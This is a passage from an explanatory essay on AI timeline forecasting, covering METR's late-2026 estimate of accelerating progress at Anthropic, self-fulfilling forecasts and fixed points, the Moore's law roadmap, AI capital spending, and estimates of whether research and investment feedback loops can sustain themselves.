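Less than three months later, the group sharply changed its forecasts. On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main estimate was that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

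In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

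The update again compares several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain in general capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
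| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The August methods agreed with one another, but if METR is right, they were all too slow. The November methods agree less closely, and most of them rely heavily on data from one company. The last one is particularly delicate. It keeps only the very few runs of the August model in which AI was speeding up progress as much by November as estimated, where each run is one set of possible inputs and the future they lead to. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and its inputs were off, but if the model itself is flawed, the remaining runs may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later.

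The new evidence is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data because the data could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

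In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group was right to move its dates earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also wondered why so many people had needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he came to doubt the forecast for a different reason. The step from AI that does AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything is a sufficiency premise, and he points out that METR's report has no evidence about it. Many people who expect AGI to take decades already accept that AI could soon automate much of AI research. They think obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will delay progress in other fields, so faster work at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

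He also questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain it, but in his reading, METR had not ruled out growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model he used, doubling that computing power relative to trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

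## When a forecast helps cause what it predicts

"AI will improve because investors are paying for it, and investors are paying because AI will improve." This can describe causes that follow one another in time, even though it sounds circular. In 2026, investors who expect better AI might give a company the money to rent more chips in 2027. The company uses the chips to train a more capable model, customers pay more for that model in 2028, and investors who see that revenue put up a larger sum for 2029. You and Bye use the term "compute feedback loop" for the part of this sequence that runs from better AI to revenue to computing power and back to better AI.

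Investors move their money in 2026 because they expect better AI, and they have that expectation in 2026 whether or not it turns out to be right. The expectation can therefore help bring about better AI without any event causing itself.

An argument about the loop between investment and AI progress can still be circular if someone's only reason to expect AI to improve is that investors will pay for it, and their only reason to expect investors to pay is that AI will improve. How much investors have already paid, and how much models improved the last time companies bought more computing power, could provide independent support.

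*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, even when the loop is real. Suppose an extra $100 million of investment improves AI enough to attract another $50 million in the next round, which attracts $25 million more, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total approaches $200 million. If each round instead attracted 20 percent more than the one before, the amounts would keep growing for as long as that lasted. How fast they grew would also depend on the length of each round. Over six years, growth of 20 percent a round multiplies the amount by about nine if a round takes six months, but only by 1.44 if it takes three years.

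A forecaster therefore has to measure the feedback loop. For AI that helps with AI research, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests measuring how strong the feedback is, how well improvements carry over to the next system, how long each cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Fast progress alone does not show that a loop sustains itself, since a company can also speed up by hiring more people.

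### Forecasts that change the odds

A rumour that a healthy bank will fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. A warning of a traffic jam can prevent it, because drivers choose another road. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the difference by distinguishing "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. AI investors have reasons to be both. A fund may buy shares because it expects other funds to buy them, while a company may decide against a data centre because it expects its rivals to build too many.

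In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster could allow for people's reactions. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year in a paper on election polls. Suppose a forecaster announces a price *P* for a crop, farmers plan around it, and the actual price is then *R*(*P*). The forecast is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*, which makes *P* a fixed point of *R*.

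They proved that a fixed point exists if *R* is continuous and bounded. This is easiest to see with probabilities. The true probability cannot be lower than an announced forecast of 0 percent or higher than one of 100 percent. If it changes continuously with the announced forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

Finding that point is harder because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

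### One consistent forecast, or two

Suppose that if everyone believes AGI has probability *p* of arriving by some date, the money this attracts makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.6*p*. If everyone believes 80 percent, the true probability is 58 percent. Their belief has raised it from the 10 percent it would be if nobody expected AGI, but their forecast is still too high. Only a forecast of 25 percent is accurate when everyone believes it, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. If forecasters started at 80 percent and kept replacing their forecast with the true probability it produced, they would announce 58, then 45, then 37, gradually approaching 25.

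Now suppose that money helps only if there is enough to fund a very large project. The true probability is 10 percent if people believe it is below 50 percent, and 70 percent otherwise.

| What people believe | True probability if it is 0.1 + 0.6*p* | True probability if it jumps at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 52% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 70% |

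In the second case, both 10 and 70 percent are self-consistent. An enthusiast who says 70 percent would be right if people believed her, and so would a sceptic who says 10 percent, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. We would have to find out what investors actually believe, and whether their money really makes as much difference as the case assumes. For both forecasts to be self-consistent, raising investors' belief from 10 to 70 percent must also raise the true probability by 60 points, which is a large effect.

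There may also be no consistent forecast. If a forecast of 50 percent or more alarmed governments into stopping the project, the true probability might be 10 percent after such a forecast and 70 percent after any lower one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing her forecast partly at random. She could announce just under 50 percent two-thirds of the time and exactly 50 percent the rest of the time, and the event would happen half the time. Her forecasts would be right on average even though each one was wrong. That may be good enough for predicting heart disease in thousands of patients, but not for predicting the first arrival of AGI, which can happen only once.

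Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match the outcomes they help produce and still be useless. Suppose the forecast sets each event's probability, so that events given a 50 percent chance happen half the time and events given 100 percent always happen. A forecaster who always says 50 percent will match the outcomes but never tell anyone which events will happen.

Rewarding accuracy may not produce the consistent forecast either, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues. One common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, honestly forecasting 25 percent gives an average penalty of 0.19. Forecasting 0 percent lowers the true probability to 10 percent, which makes the event easier to predict, so the average penalty falls to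 0.10 even though the forecast is wrong.

### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, which later became international. It set out what each new generation of chips would need and when. A chip maker cannot start a new generation until its suppliers have the right machines and chemicals ready, but suppliers don't want to be ready years before anyone will buy. The roadmap gave them all the same dates. Companies also tried to beat those dates for fear of falling behind, and in the late 1990s new generations arrived about every two years instead of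 every three.

This is reasonable evidence that a forecast can speed up what it predicts, but we don't know what would have happened without the roadmap. The trend had already lasted over 25 years when the first roadmap came out. Farmer and Lafond also found steady cost declines in many products, including milk, that had no comparable roadmap. The roadmap probably did more to help companies coordinate than to make the progress possible.

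It also failed when physical limits prevented the predicted progress. The 2001 edition expected processors to run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. The companies were as well coordinated on speed as on transistor size, but speeds stalled at around 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use enough to stop faster chips from overheating.

Cost was another limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in semiconductors has required ever more research. They cite a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growing chip sales paid for the researchers. By 2015 Intel said its doublings were taking about two and a half years, and the industry published the last of these roadmaps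 in 2016.

AI forecasts could coordinate companies in a similar way. Power companies, chip makers and AI companies each need the others to expand, and a shared expectation of rapid progress makes expanding less risky. But chip engineers knew roughly what the next generation of chips had to do, and each generation was a modest improvement on chips already on sale. Nobody has a comparable list of steps to AGI. A shared belief can lead companies to build the data centres, but the sufficiency premise, that AGI will follow once they are running, still needs separate support.

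### What the spending shows

In 2025 the venture capitalist David Cahn claimed in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only AGI would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. He was referring to plans for data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought the probability of AGI implied by this spending and the probability implied by scientists' reasoning were moving apart.

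Cahn's claim that the spending cannot pay off without AGI is a link premise. A backward argument for AGI would also need the premise that the spending will pay off. The plans show at most that the spending will happen, and companies can build data centres that lose money.

The link is also open to doubt. One reader replied that AI agents short of AGI might raise productivity across the world economy by 3 percent, which would be worth over $3 trillion a year. AI companies would receive only part of that. But Anthropic's annual revenue run rate has grown from a little over $5 billion when Cahn was writing to $81 billion, so AI short of AGI can justify more spending now than it could then.

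Even if Cahn is right, investors need not think AGI is likely. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and will return $1 trillion if AGI arrives but only $40 billion if it doesn't. Only AGI would justify the project, but a chance of AGI just over 6 percent is enough for it to break even on average. If the return without AGI were $95 billion, a chance of about half a percent would be enough. To infer from investors' spending how likely they think AGI is, we would need to know what they expect to earn with and without it.

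The forum post *Finance and AI Timelines* made a related point about share prices in 2025. Investors then valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, even though the last was a start-up that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. If all three had a similar chance of building AGI, most of OpenAI's extra value came from the hope that it would become another Google or Facebook. The valuations are now far out of date, but a high price can still reflect hopes of ordinary profits. The post also predicted that investors would demand those profits in the next downturn, which would push companies away from AGI research and towards products like customer-service agents.

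Anthropic's spending commitments are firmer evidence of what it believes than announcements are, because some of the contracts make it pay for computing capacity even if it does not use it. EconoTimes reports that the company has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

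But these payments require far less than $10 trillion in revenue. After the first year, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Revenue of $200 billion a year would cover that and leave $83 billion for everything else, so Anthropic could honour the commitments without AGI. The commitments show that it expects to keep growing, but they don't show that it expects to earn only $200 billion a year, because it could sign more contracts later.

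They also do not guarantee any revenue, because they commit Anthropic to buy from its suppliers and do not commit any customers to buy from Anthropic. They do make one step of the investment loop more dependable, since much of the computing power will probably get built even if enthusiasm fades, unless Anthropic can't pay. That computing power does not by itself determine how capable the models trained on it will be.

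Heavy spending might even delay AGI. Cahn worried that AI companies were hiring away doctoral students and putting nearly all their money into one approach. If AGI needs a scientific idea from somewhere else, spending driven by the belief that AGI is near could hold it back.

### How strong the loops are

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole loop in which investment pays for chips and research, these let AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output funds more investment. Users can change the model's assumptions about how much computing full automation requires, how well AI substitutes for people, the limits on hardware efficiency, and the cost of expanding capacity quickly.

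In the basic version of the simulation, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest. This gives a forecast of how much investment would be worthwhile if automation required a certain amount of computing. The user supplies that requirement, so treating high investment in the simulation as evidence that automation is near would be circular. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about the requirement and lets them learn from results. Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to slow investment and automation.

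Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the research loop. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. To find the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** They assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.
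- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the least certain number. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

If each point adds 15 percent to researchers' productivity, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to produce about another 1 percent. The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 percent. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 percent,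 then about 0.3 percent, and the gains shrink toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Their calculation is very rough, and other plausible inputs change the answer:

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI speeds up only the third of research spending that goes on salaries | 15% | 3% |
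| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Use only the latest seven months of staff surveys | 15% | 18% |

The one-third figure comes from an estimate of researchers' share of the cost of training models, and the tenfold figure is the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The last row uses the rise from 1.25x to 4x in the speed-up staff reported, and assumes Anthropic's models kept gaining about one point a month. If they gained ten points in those seven months, the estimate falls to 12 percent, below the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 4x figure is very likely too high.

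Other evidence also suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic is further evidence. But a single jump in speed could still come from a feedback loop that dies away, because speed has to keep rising in a self-sustaining loop.

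The calculation also leaves out the investment loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. On their figures, doubling the computing used for training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, so a 4.5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of revenue. That would be just enough to pay for the doubled computing, and adding the investment loop to the research loop would take the total past the threshold. But much of the revenue growth had other causes, such as more firms adopting existing AI, so the investment loop is probably weaker than this.

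The loop also depends on what investors expect. Cunningham and colleagues note that these expectations finance the AI companies' budgets more than current revenue does. This can speed the loop up, because the money arrives before the customers do, but it can also stop the loop if expectations fall.

Obstacles elsewhere could weaken both loops. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in training, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one came to need no computing, efficiency would only double. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers might still make slow progress if they could not divide up and recombine their work. Local opposition has also led to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data centre projects in three years. But companies learn from one another, and *Recursive Criticality of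 AI Self-Improvement* finds that shared improvements can make the field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

AI might also speed up only research whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and it could leave most of the economy largely unchanged. Since AGI in the revenue argument is about AI research, a narrow loop could produce it long before any company earned $10 trillion.
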